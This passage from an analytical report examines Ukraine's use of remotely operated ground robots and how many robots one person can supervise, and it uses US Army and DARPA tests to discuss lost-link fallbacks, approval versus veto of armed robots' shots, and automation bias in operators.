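The evidence is better for the territorial gains than for the casualty figures. In September the corps claimed control of 125 square kilometres, 50 of them retaken from Russia, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Operațiunea Vivaldi*. By November the reported gain was 277 square kilometres, and independent analysts who map the front had recorded the advance. The corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, claimed that Russia lost around seven times as many troops as Ukraine, but Reuters could not verify this.

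A widely repeated count of robot missions in the Vivaldi operation looks doubtful. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) credits its robots with about 15,700 missions and 3,300 tons of cargo. The defence ministry had counted 15,729 missions for the whole country between 1 and 20 August. The mission counts are so close that someone may have attributed the national total to Vivaldi by mistake.

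Even if every claim is right, it is hard to say how much the robots contributed, because the corps used them together with jamming, deception, artillery and some of Ukraine's best troops. The analyst Rob Lee told Reuters that the area also had fewer drones than some other parts of the front.

### One evacuation, step by step

In March 2026 commanders sent a ground robot called a Bizon to evacuate a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. Bidochko outlines the mission but does not name the crew or give their roles. Accounts of other missions suggest how the crew would have divided the work.

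Planners choose the route. At Lyptsi, staff officers chose it using aerial images, which they checked for craters and trenches that could trap a robot. Units can plan and track missions for both ground robots and aerial drones in Delta, the Ukrainian military's digital map and command system.

An operator then drives the robot by video. Ukrainian ground robots typically move at up to 15 kilometres an hour, but the Bizon took 12 hours to make a round trip of about 24 kilometres, an average of about two kilometres an hour. The operator needs a working link throughout. Crews switch between radio, satellite internet, fibre-optic cable and relays carried by aerial drones, depending on the distance, the terrain and the jamming.

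Other crews watch from the air and can warn the driver of danger. In the Third Army Corps, an officer called a battle captain sees a shared live picture and coordinates the units directly, without waiting for approval from higher up. On the Pokrovsk mission, a Russian drone hit the Bizon and its crew briefly lost contact with it, so the operator could neither steer the robot nor see what was happening to it. The link returned and the wounded soldier survived.

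Bidochko does not say who could have decided to abandon the Bizon. The operator would probably be the first to know that it was stuck, but a commander seems more likely to decide, because a replacement takes another robot and more of a crew's time. In another rescue, Russian forces had trapped a Ukrainian soldier near their positions for 33 days. Six robots failed to reach him before a seventh brought him back on a 64-kilometre journey, so someone decided six times to try again. Abandoning a robot is a much harder decision once the casualty is aboard.

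### Prisoners, positions and losses

In July 2025 the Third Assault Brigade claimed to have captured a Russian position and its surviving defenders without using infantry. According to the brigade's statement, quoted by Defense One (2026), one robot had destroyed a dugout and a second was approaching when the soldiers inside announced their surrender. Aerial drones then guided them to Ukrainian lines. Soldiers can surrender to an explosive robot only if the robot or its operator recognises the surrender in time, and the brigade did not explain who recognised this one or who stopped the second robot.

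Other counts of prisoners are small. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* reports that NC13, a ground-robot unit in the Third Army Corps, says at least two Russians have surrendered to its robots. The special operations unit Artan says its robots rescued 45 soldiers and transported prisoners in the summer of 2026. Artan did not disclose how many robots it used or how many journeys they made, as London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) points out, so we can't calculate a success rate.

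Noone (2026) reports in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* that Ukraine has also increasingly used robots to hold and retake ground. The best-known example is a tracked robot that guarded an area for 45 days, according to a Ukrainian officer quoted by NDTV. It left every evening to recharge and returned in the morning, so it did not hold the area continuously by itself.

Figures for losses are patchy. The head of the robot maker Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade had reported losing two to five ground robots a day. At that rate, the brigade would need 60 to 150 replacements a month. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 4,073 Russian ground robots destroyed or disabled between January and 23 November 2026, with video of each hit, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). Ukraine has an obvious reason to publicise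 Russian losses but not its own.

### How much the robots do by themselves

In an analysis described by Military Times, two retired US soldiers say most Ukrainian ground robots are remotely operated or have only limited autonomy. NC13's operators work from a command centre, using handheld controllers and video from the battlefield. Reuters saw them fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees this way. Bidochko reports that most systems sold as autonomous follow set paths or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. She also cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics that at most 1% of systems used in combat are truly autonomous. That figure is one executive's guess and isn't limited to ground robots.

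Some weapons may operate with more autonomy. In July 2026 a sea drone landed an armed robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it fired at Russian targets using AI-assisted targeting. Bidochko does not say whether a person approved each shot. Ukrainian units are also testing automated turrets that shoot down drones, and NDTV reports that these have worked several times in combat.

Remote control also gives outsiders some influence over the robots. Many drones and other uncrewed systems in Operation Vivaldi depended on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service. In October, when the operation was largely over, Ukraine said it suddenly faced limits on its use of Starshield, and it was unclear who had ordered them. Russian jammers also target satellite links, so Ukrainian developers are working on robots that can navigate without satellite positioning and carry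 on or return when they lose contact.

For now, robots reduce the danger to soldiers more clearly than the number of soldiers needed. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka said in the Kyiv Independent's 2025 article *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* that every ground robot needs a crew and that his battalion had cut risk but not personnel. Biletskyi wants robots to replace about a third of his corps's frontline troops by the end of 2026, but some of those soldiers may still be needed as operators and mechanics.

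Ukraine's experience is good evidence that a remotely operated robot and its crew can do useful work where soldiers would otherwise have to go themselves. The 3rd Assault Brigade says that its robots' monthly deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later, and that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. But this compares robots and their crews with soldiers on foot or in vehicles. Nobody has published a comparison with fully autonomous robots on the same routes, so there is not yet enough evidence from the war to tell whether teams do better than robots acting alone. Ukraine's heavy use of remote operation also doesn't show that full autonomy would fail, since its forces have barely tried it.

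### Who answers for an armed robot

The defence ministry's mission statistics and the brigades' accounts of Lyptsi and Vivaldi contain no Ukrainian rule on who is accountable when an armed ground robot harms the wrong person. Such a rule may exist elsewhere, since press releases and interviews are unlikely to include it. The Third Assault Brigade said that the soldiers who surrendered to its robots were taken prisoner "according to the regulations", which suggests that it applied its ordinary rules for prisoners.

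Remote operation makes it easier to find the people involved. If each robot has one driver, investigators can ask who was steering and who sent the robot there. Delta's mission records could help them, but a record of a robot's route would not by itself show what its operator could see or who ordered the operator to fire.

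## How many robots one person can supervise

Remotely operated robots like Ukraine's each need a crew, so they free up few soldiers. An army that wants more robots than operators has to split each operator's attention, so at times nobody will be watching a particular robot.

Operational responsibility depends partly on the operator's attention. Steering, watching, approving and reporting all take time, and an operator with four video feeds can look closely at only one at a time. Whether she can carry out these duties depends on how long each robot can operate without her and how long she must spend on it when it needs help.

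### The fan-out formula

In 2004 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood studied "fan-out", the number of robots that one person can control. A common form of the estimate is:

**robots per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its work stops or becomes unsafe. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to check the robot, decide what it should do and instruct it before leaving it alone again.

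The formula assumes that the operator attends to her robots in turn. With N robots, she leaves each one alone while she deals with the other N − 1, which takes N − 1 interaction times. That time must not exceed the neglect time, so N − 1 can be at most the neglect time divided by the interaction time. The formula then adds one for the robot she is dealing with now.

Suppose a supply robot can run unattended for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention. One person can run 90/30 + 1 = 4 such robots. If contact with the enemy cuts the 90 seconds to 15, the result is 15/30 + 1 = 1.5, which in practice means one robot. An operator who still has all four leaves each one unattended for 90 seconds at a time, so each is overdue for attention for 75 seconds of every two minutes.

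Neglect time depends on the situation as well as the robot. A robot parked behind a wall might be safe to leave alone for an hour, while the same robot crossing a village street might need checking every few seconds. So a manufacturer can't give a single span of control for its product.

Olsen and Wood tested their idea with people who assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, and that Olsen and Wood thought this number depended heavily on the task. The 2014 paper, an online study of large swarms of simple robots, found some tasks with no such plateau. It also cites experiments in which interface design strongly affected how many robots a person could control. Eight is therefore not a general limit, and it was measured in simulation, not in combat.

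Engineers can raise the number by making robots safe to leave alone for longer or quicker to instruct. The US Army Research Laboratory has demonstrated commands in ordinary language that are meant to reduce soldiers' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. If such commands cut interaction time from 30 seconds to 10, the formula would allow ten robots instead of four. But the operator may spend much of the 30 seconds looking at the robot's surroundings, and quicker commands wouldn't shorten that time.

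### What the formula leaves out

Four robots that each need 30 seconds of attention every two minutes take up all of an operator's time, leaving her none to answer the radio, look around her position or drink water. If other work takes 30 seconds of every two minutes, she can run only three robots.

The formula also assumes that robots need attention one after another, but two may get stuck at the same time, and one ambush can affect all four. If all four need help at once and each takes 30 seconds, the last one waits 90 seconds. That delay may not matter for a cargo robot behind cover, but it does for one carrying a casualty along an exposed road.

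An operator who returns to a robot must first work out where it is, what it was doing and what has changed. If this takes 15 seconds on top of the original 30, the formula gives 90/45 + 1 = 3 robots. An estimate that counts only the time spent giving commands will be too high.

The formula never gives less than one robot per person, even when neglect time is zero, so it can't describe a robot that needs two people, such as a driver and a gunner.

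### The US Army's robotic combat vehicles

In a 2019 test, the US Army ran four robots from two control vehicles. The robots were old M113 tracked carriers fitted for remote control, and the control vehicles were converted Bradley infantry fighting vehicles. Fox News reported that the robots scouted, called for indirect fire and attacked targets when people directed them to.

Soldiers used the same arrangement in a month-long experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, according to Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*. The robots' target recognition could help gunners only while the vehicles stood still, according to Defense News' *Heavy robotic combat vehicles put to test in the Colorado mountains* (2020). In live-fire exercises the crews often reached qualifying gunnery scores, but Forster, Scharine and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy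 Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, found only low to moderate trust among crew members.

In July 2024 a cavalry platoon again used two control vehicles for four robots on reconnaissance and security missions. The U.S. Army reports that the platoon needed a third control vehicle to work effectively and to communicate on different radio networks. That September it took three control vehicles and four robots to a larger exercise. Because radio communication was one reason for the third vehicle, its addition doesn't show that supervising the robots alone was too much work.

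Each control vehicle carries a crew, so two control vehicles for four robots can mean more than one operator for every two robots. Colonel Scott Shaw, who worked on the Army's requirements for ground forces, said in 2024 that in some cases it took two soldiers to run one robot. At that ratio, four robots would need eight operators. The Army wanted one soldier to control many robots.

### One commander and a swarm

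The best-known evidence that one person can supervise a very large number of robots comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In its final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person at a time directed a swarm of small ground and aerial robots through a mock town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

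The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander mostly gave orders to groups, for example to survey a building. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones for part of the time.

The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. They counted a score of 60 or more, on a scale of 0 to 100, as overload. Over twelve shifts, about 3% of usable estimates (377 of 12,181) reached that level.

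Some periods were harder than average. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, the team tried to launch as many vehicles as possible. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed the commander overloaded. The swarm sent out 74 vehicles in that time, so equal attention would have given each about 28 seconds. The commander could manage them only because the opening plan contained eight group tasks rather than 74 separate ones.

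The number of vehicles also seems to have mattered less than whether the system was working. The longest overload of the exercise lasted over four minutes. It came the next day during repeated network failures, when the team had just switched to 30 simulated vehicles. Half an hour later, the commander was directing more than 100 simulated vehicles, with a workload mostly in the normal range.

These results are limited evidence that one person can supervise 100 ground robots. On 16 November, only 10 of the 91 real vehicles were ground robots. The two commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it since 2017. Other people changed batteries, monitored safety and relayed messages, and a team leader told the commander which tasks to assign. Both commanders worked at once to control the largest swarm, which had 140 real vehicles. The researchers expected visual workload to be a main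 part of the job, but they had to estimate it with a model because the headset prevented eye tracking.

Ordinary soldiers have managed much smaller numbers. In a US Army exercise in Louisiana in 2026, one soldier tried to fly three drones, and the brigade commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said it "didn't work that well". One of his companies later flew three to five per operator with fewer problems, according to Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026). Bell wants 15 to 30 per operator. These figures are for aerial drones, and Bell also noted that his ground robots got stuck. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a separate DARPA test in which one operator sent four self-driving ground vehicles to search an area and had to approve any shot.

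### The 2026 simulation

On 30 September 2026 the Army Research Laboratory reported a two-week simulation in which 13 soldiers operated a formation of one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared set of small drones against a human-controlled enemy. The soldiers quickly developed ways to coordinate, and the workload they reported stayed stable as missions became more complex, according to Military Times.

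This is encouraging for a team with a similar makeup, but it isn't evidence that one person can supervise many robots. Thirteen soldiers for two ground robots, an aircraft and some drones is a high ratio of people to machines, even if some of the soldiers took turns. The exercise was also only a simulation.

Self-reported workload can also mislead. On the visitors' day at Fort Campbell, the commander's own ratings were below the sensor-based estimates throughout the busiest period. The sensor-based estimates may have been partly wrong, because stress raises heart rate without any extra work. Still, an army should also measure what soldiers miss, for example by recording how long a stopped robot goes without help or how many people near a vehicle the operator fails to notice.

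### A handover from robot to person

If a fallen tree blocks the track ahead of a self-driving supply robot, the robot's software has to detect the problem, stop the vehicle and perhaps look for a way round. Blocked vehicles in OFFSET tried to free themselves before the commander stepped in, which left the commander with less to attend to when it worked.

If the robot stays stuck, it sends an alert. The operator has to notice the alert, make sure the robot she is working with is safe to leave, and then work out where the blocked robot is, which way it is facing and who is nearby. It matters that the blocked robot has stopped, because at a walking pace it would travel about 14 metres in the ten seconds she might need to get her bearings.

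In Adams and colleagues' data, this reorientation appears to be among the hardest parts of the job. On the visitors' day, workload peaked while the commander was working out which vehicles were still blocked and whether returning vehicles had finished their task or been knocked out. The longest overload of that shift came during a similar count.

The operator then takes control, and the display must clearly show that she has it. If she thinks the robot is still steering itself after the software has handed over control, nobody is steering. She drives the robot round the tree, sets its next goal and watches until it moves off correctly. All of this counts as interaction time.

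Handovers to manual control can be rare and still decide a mission. In an underground DARPA competition, one supervisor ran four robots for an hour. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that the supervisor drove by hand only to launch the robots and on five later occasions, and calls those interventions crucial to the result. The supervisor spent the rest of the hour watching video and checking what the robots had found. The team had first designed its robots to need very little human input, but according to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), manual control was sometimes the only way to recover a robot.

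Sometimes the software doesn't start a handover because it doesn't detect that anything is wrong. In an early round of the underground competition, the same team's supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for an object. An operator with automation bias or too many robots to supervise might have accepted those reports.

### A lost link

When a robot drives into a gully or behind a building, its video may freeze and commands may arrive late. The robot's software waits a set time before treating the link as lost. If the wait is very short, the robot halts at every dip in the ground, but with a 30-second wait, a robot at walking pace can travel about 42 metres after the operator can no longer stop it.

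Once the fallback behaviour begins, the operator has only a last known position and an old picture, and she can't tell whether the robot is hidden or destroyed. She can wait, try another radio band, send up a relay or ask someone to go and look. Some systems do part of this themselves. In the 2020 Army trial the radios switched bands when the testers jammed them, and one of the underground robots dropped communication beacons on its supervisor's order.

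When the link returns, the operator checks the robot's position and condition. She also has to cancel any earlier command that could still take effect, such as an order to advance that she sent before friendly soldiers moved in front of the robot. She then follows the same steps as in any other handover.

A broken link can create a lot of work, as it did on the second difficult day at Fort Campbell. After a launch in high wind, the commander's display showed no vehicle data for several minutes, and some of the aerial drones began to fall. Colleagues asked the commander to bring the drones back, but the commander couldn't issue the orders until the data returned.

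Jamming is worse for an operator supervising several robots, because one jammer can cut off all of them at once. The robots then start their fallback behaviours at the same time, and all of them need checking when the links return. If each check takes 30 seconds, an operator with four robots finishes the last one two minutes after the links return.

### Stop, return or continue

A robot without a link can stop, go back or carry on. Each option is dangerous in different circumstances.

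| Fallback | Where it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Behind cover, or near people the robot might hit | It blocks a track, strands a casualty or sits in the open as a target |
| Return | On a known route that is still clear | It meets soldiers or civilians who have moved onto the route, or leads the enemy to the unit |
| Continue | On a short, simple supply run through jamming | It follows an outdated plan, and nobody can stop it |

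Robots sometimes need a person's help to return. In the underground competition, the supervisor ordered one robot home three times while also driving it by hand through fog.

It also depends on navigation. If the enemy is jamming satellite positioning as well as the radio, the robot has to find its way back with its cameras or other sensors. It may only need to reverse a short distance to the last place where the link worked, rather than return all the way home.

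The best response to a lost link can change during a single trip. An evacuation robot might stop on the way out, when it is empty, but continue on the way back, when it is carrying a patient along a route it has just driven. Someone has to choose these settings before departure. If the robot loses its link and drives into a group of soldiers, investigators should ask who chose "continue" and what that person knew about the route. The operator could not intervene after the link failed, so she should be held responsible only if she chose the setting or knowingly sent the robot into a place where links fail.

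### When the task cannot be done

The same reasoning applies to the corporal in the earlier invented case, who supervised four robots although her unit's trials had supported two. Suppose each robot could be left alone for 30 seconds on that track at night and then needed 30 seconds of attention. The formula gives a limit of two robots. With four, each robot waited a minute too long for attention in every two-minute cycle. Her commander had given her a duty that nobody could perform, so responsibility for that unwatched time moves to the commander.

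The corporal keeps some of the responsibility even if she was given too many robots to supervise. She could still watch the most dangerous robot first, halt any she couldn't watch and report that she was overloaded. If she was free to do these things and kept quiet, she has to answer for that. If her orders were to keep all four moving, the commander has to answer for that too.

A commander might object that nobody told him he had assigned too many robots to one operator. This is a good defence if the testers ran the trials in daylight, without an enemy, and presented the result as valid for all conditions, in which case they are partly responsible. The defence is poor if he had received the trial report or operators had already complained.

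A commander may sometimes have a good reason to knowingly exceed the limit. If a position is running out of ammunition, sending four poorly supervised robots may be better than sending soldiers on foot. But the decision to take that risk is the commander's, and he shouldn't later blame the result on the operator's inattention.

One OFFSET commander described a smaller version of this problem. The software was assigning both real and simulated vehicles to tasks, so the commander had to select the simulated drones in the launch area by hand and start only those. Starting a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew standing there. The commander felt "red lined" by the constant manual selection. If a real drone had taken off, blaming only the person who clicked on it would have been misleading, because others had set a task in which a slip was likely and dangerous.

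Giving the cavalry platoon a third control vehicle was a better response, because the Army changed the assignment instead of asking the same crews to try harder. Orders could also reduce the number of robots each operator controls in combat. For example, an operator might control four robots on a quiet track, with instructions to park three of them behind cover as soon as shooting starts. Whether a court would hold an overloaded operator liable is a separate question.

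## Who decides when a robot may fire

If an operator overlooks an armed robot's mistake, somebody may die, whereas overlooking a stuck supply robot usually just causes a delay. One common safeguard is to have a person approve every shot. How much this helps depends on the steps before and after the approval, and on what the person can see and do at each step.

DARPA tested four self-driving vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. The test was part of RACER, a programme that develops software for off-road driving. According to DARPA, the software works on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors and needs neither satellite positioning nor a mapped route. Campbell and Slayton (2026) report in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* that US European Command asked for the demonstration to explore whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops and locate enemy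 forces.

### One engagement in six steps

The test began with a simulated threat warning based on satellite images. The operator sent the four vehicles to search the area. One drove ahead while the other three waited.

An engagement begins with detection, which means finding a possible target. Halfway up a hill, the lead vehicle detected one and stopped to wait for orders. Software can search for hours, but the operator mostly sees only what it selects, so her approval can't correct its failure to detect an enemy gun or a child beside it. The satellite warning could also have been wrong. The robots would then have searched the wrong place, and the operator would already have expected to find an enemy there.

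Identification means working out what the object is and whose it is. Software can compare its shape with examples from its training data. In the Fort Knox test, the operator received a cropped image of each detection, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish news report. Cropping makes the object larger but leaves out its surroundings. The image might clearly show a tracked vehicle without showing that it is part of a friendly column or that its crew has abandoned it.

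Someone then has to make the legal judgement of whether the object is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can supply some of the information. The UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes an interface in which the operator enters a target's coordinates and the system responds with its own coordinates and an estimate of the damage to the surroundings. That estimate will be too low if nobody knows that a family is sheltering in the house next door. The judgement can also go wrong if the target's crew is trying to surrender outside the camera's view.

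Authorisation is the decision to allow an attack, made by someone with the authority to do so. The RACER vehicles moved, detected and tracked by themselves, but they didn't fire until a person told them to. The lead vehicle also carried a drone that could take a closer look or attack with explosives, so the operator could do more than approve or reject a target. This helps an operator who is unsure, but it also creates a new risk that she orders an attack when she thinks she is ordering a closer look.

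During firing, the machine aims, tracks the target and releases the weapon. In the test, a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away. The scene can change between approval and impact. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would take about 14 seconds to cover that distance, and someone could walk 19 metres in that time. To stop the attack, the operator would need a live picture and a working abort command.

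The last step is to assess what the attack did. Tom's Hardware reports that at Fort Knox the last robot crossed a ridge to assess the area. Software can compare images from before and after a strike, while the operator sees smoke or a wreck. She might order a second strike on wounded people whom the law now protects, or take a burning vehicle as proof that it was the right vehicle. An army that assesses its attacks badly will not discover how many mistakes its operators approve.

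The demonstration showed that the system could go from a satellite image to a simulated attack. The Army called it the first complete test of this kind, and about two dozen military and government visitors watched. But OKDIARIO notes that nobody has published figures for hits, misses or response times. We therefore don't know how often the software was wrong or whether the operator rejected anything. DARPA planned another test for December to get soldiers' opinions.

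### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

At Fort Knox, a person had to approve each attack. An army could instead let the robot fire unless a person vetoes the shot within a set time. Or a person could limit the target, area and time before the mission and let the robot fire by itself within those limits.

Approval and veto can look almost the same on a screen, because in both cases the operator sees a possible target and can allow or prevent the attack. If she does not respond because she is busy, confused or asleep, the robot fires under a veto system but not under an approval system.

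| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Where it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each shot | The robot holds its fire | Targets that can wait, especially near civilians | The operator approves out of habit, or too late |
| Veto | The robot fires | Defence against incoming rockets | The operator has too little time to notice a mistake |
| Limits set beforehand | The robot fires within the limits | Jamming, in an area without civilians | Someone unexpected enters the area |

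Losing the communications link has the same effect as the operator doing nothing. If the operator must approve firing, the robot can't fire until the link returns. If the operator can only veto it, the robot will fire without supervision unless it is programmed to hold fire when the link is lost. Its designers therefore have to decide whether it may fire when the operator doesn't respond.

Jamming, the need for speed and a shortage of operators can all rule out live supervision. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish from the British defence laboratory Dstl, also lists information too complex for a person to process. It argues that control in advance may then be the only feasible option. Ethicists have also proposed exercising this kind of control through written instructions.

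Suppose a commander allows a robot to fire at armoured vehicles in one square kilometre of empty fields for half an hour. After twenty minutes, several families cross the fields on tractors. The robot is still within its permitted area and time, so their safety depends on whether it can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle. The commander could have reduced the danger by ordering it to stop firing as soon as it detected anyone on foot, or by allowing ten minutes instead of thirty. Boardman and McNeish say that people who set such limits must anticipate possible moral and legal problems, which is much harder in a town than in a field.

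An army can also combine limits on the robot with operator approval. If a robot may nominate targets only inside a small area, the operator has fewer images to check and can spend longer on each. This seems better than either measure alone when there is time to get approval and the communications link works.

### How many mistakes get through

A simple calculation shows how much an operator's approval can help. A "nomination" here is a target that the software proposes.

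**wrong engagements = nominations × error rate × (1 − share of errors the operator catches)**

As an illustration, suppose the software nominates 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. An operator who catches 80% of the errors lets 2 wrong targets through, and one who catches 30% lets 7 through. Without an operator, the robot would attack all 10.

Operators also reject nominations that are correct:

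**correct targets rejected = nominations × (1 − error rate) × share of correct nominations the operator rejects**

When the operator rejects a correct nomination, the enemy gun she spares can go on to kill soldiers. If she rejects 10% of the 90 correct nominations, she spares 9 targets.

| Operator | Wrong engagements | Correct targets rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects 30% at random, without looking | 7 | 27 |
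| Catches 30% of errors, rejects 10% of correct nominations | 7 | 9 |
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects 10% of correct nominations | 2 | 9 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 90 |

An operator who rejects 30% of nominations at random will catch, on average, 30% of the errors. An army therefore has to know what share of correct nominations its operators reject, as well as what share of errors they catch, to tell judgement from luck.

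Better software can lead to more wrong engagements. Puscas describes the "automation conundrum": as automation becomes more reliable, the people who oversee it become less likely to notice critical information and to take over when needed. Suppose an update cuts the software's errors from 10 to 5 per 100 nominations, but the operator relaxes and catches only 30% of them instead of 80%. Wrong engagements then rise from 2 to 3.5. At that lower catch rate, the update would reduce wrong engagements only if the software made fewer than 3 errors per 100 nominations.

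What the robot does by default also matters. Suppose the operator has time to check only half of the nominations and catches 80% of the errors among them. If the robot attacks unless she vetoes, it attacks the 5 wrong targets she never checked and the 1 she missed, 6 in total. If it needs her approval, it attacks only 1 wrong target, the one she missed, but it also leaves alone the 45 correct targets she had no time to check. That may be acceptable if the targets are parked vehicles, but not if they are rockets on their way to her own position.

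When a person only sets limits beforehand, nobody catches errors during the mission, so the limits have to reduce the number of nominations or the error rate. If they cut nominations from 100 to 20 and the error rate stays at 10%, the robot attacks 2 wrong targets, the same number as with the careful operator, but it does not attack the 72 correct targets outside the limits.

This calculation gives every error the same weight, as do the average scores in the team experiments. It also assumes that the operator adds no errors, such as attacking something the software had correctly labelled as civilian.

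### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias predictably makes operators catch fewer of the software's mistakes. An operator makes an error of commission if she approves an attack on a tractor because the software has marked it as an enemy vehicle, and an error of omission if she overlooks a man lying beside the road because the software hasn't marked him.

Experimental results differ on how strong this bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who judged things they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as in all four studies that found no evidence of the bias. The review suggests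 that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the machine carefully.

This is encouraging for armies, since soldiers have strong reasons not to shoot the wrong person. But an expert in a quiet office may check a machine more carefully than a soldier who hasn't slept and is under fire. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, cites earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight of military AI a formality.

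Few experiments have studied military users. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant identified a target in a written scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design measures both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they should trust it. The cadets were less prone to both than the public.

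Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but they accept that they can't prove it. Cadets differ from the public in other ways, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The study also tested future officers with a 12-minute questionnaire rather than operators with a live weapon. The comparison shows that the cadets did better than the public, but not whether they did well enough to approve attacks.

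Reliable machines may be the hardest to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The finding supports the assumption behind the software update in the calculation, but we can't use it to estimate how far an operator's catch rate would fall.

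People can also trust a correct machine too little. Accounts conflict on whether this happened in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Puscas writes that a poor interface led to the airliner being identified as a fighter jet, and that the crew trusted Aegis too much to challenge it. The incident is therefore not clear evidence of either too little trust or too much. In both accounts, people were involved in the decision and failed to prevent the disaster.

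### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Puscas reports that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Their displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and they lacked training in a highly complex system in which their role was to step in only when something went wrong.

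In principle, a person could have stopped these attacks, but the crew had only ten seconds to notice that something was wrong, work out what it was and act, and some of their information was false. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, concluded from experience with such systems that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

Requiring the crew's approval to fire might not have saved the two aircraft, because a crew that believes a missile is coming and has ten seconds to respond will probably approve. More time, accurate displays or better training might have helped more.

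We can't infer from these incidents how often vetoes fail, because successful vetoes attract much less attention. Air defence is also an unusually hard case, since the crew may die if they wait. A ground robot that has found a parked vehicle can often wait several minutes while its operator looks again. But the operator of a robot under fire may have no more time than the Patriot crews had.

### What the interface must show

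The interface limits the share of errors an operator can catch. Suppose 4 of the software's 10 errors are impossible to recognise from a cropped image, perhaps because the evidence is outside the frame. Even an operator who judges every image perfectly can then catch only 6. A wider image might let her catch more.

Puscas names three things that an operator needs from an autonomous system. She must be able to observe its status, predict its behaviour and influence what it does. For an armed ground robot, this suggests that the display should show:

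- the target in its surroundings, with the time of the image and the positions of friendly soldiers
- which functions the robot is performing by itself, and whether conditions are still within what it can handle
- what it will do next if she does nothing
- how to stop it, and whether the link still works.

She also needs a way to investigate. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where they needed to look without controlling the aircraft. Someone who doubts a robot's nomination has a similar need, and the drone on the lead vehicle at Fort Knox could have met it.

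It is harder to show how confident the software is. Puscas discusses a display that gives an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. An operator can't tell from this number whether 87% is enough, or what the other 13% means. The software might be unsure which of two enemy vehicles it has found, or whether the vehicle is a school bus. Naming the alternative would probably be more useful. Puscas also cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from it, so the problems with a single percentage don't justify hiding uncertainty altogether.

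Longer explanations take time to read and, as Ryseff argues, can make people defer to the software. Many specialists believe that simplifying the screen only hides a system's complexity from its user. One proposal is for the system to alert the operator clearly when its confidence is low or it needs her input, but this won't help when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

Even a good interface can't keep an operator alert indefinitely. Puscas finds it unreasonable to expect people to watch a machine constantly and step in at the right moment. It can help to give the operator tasks, such as looking for particular objects, exploring anomalies or answering prompts to check the system's status. The tasks have to be meaningful, because an operator who only has to press a button every five minutes to show that she is awake may learn to press it without looking.

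### How training changes the catch rate

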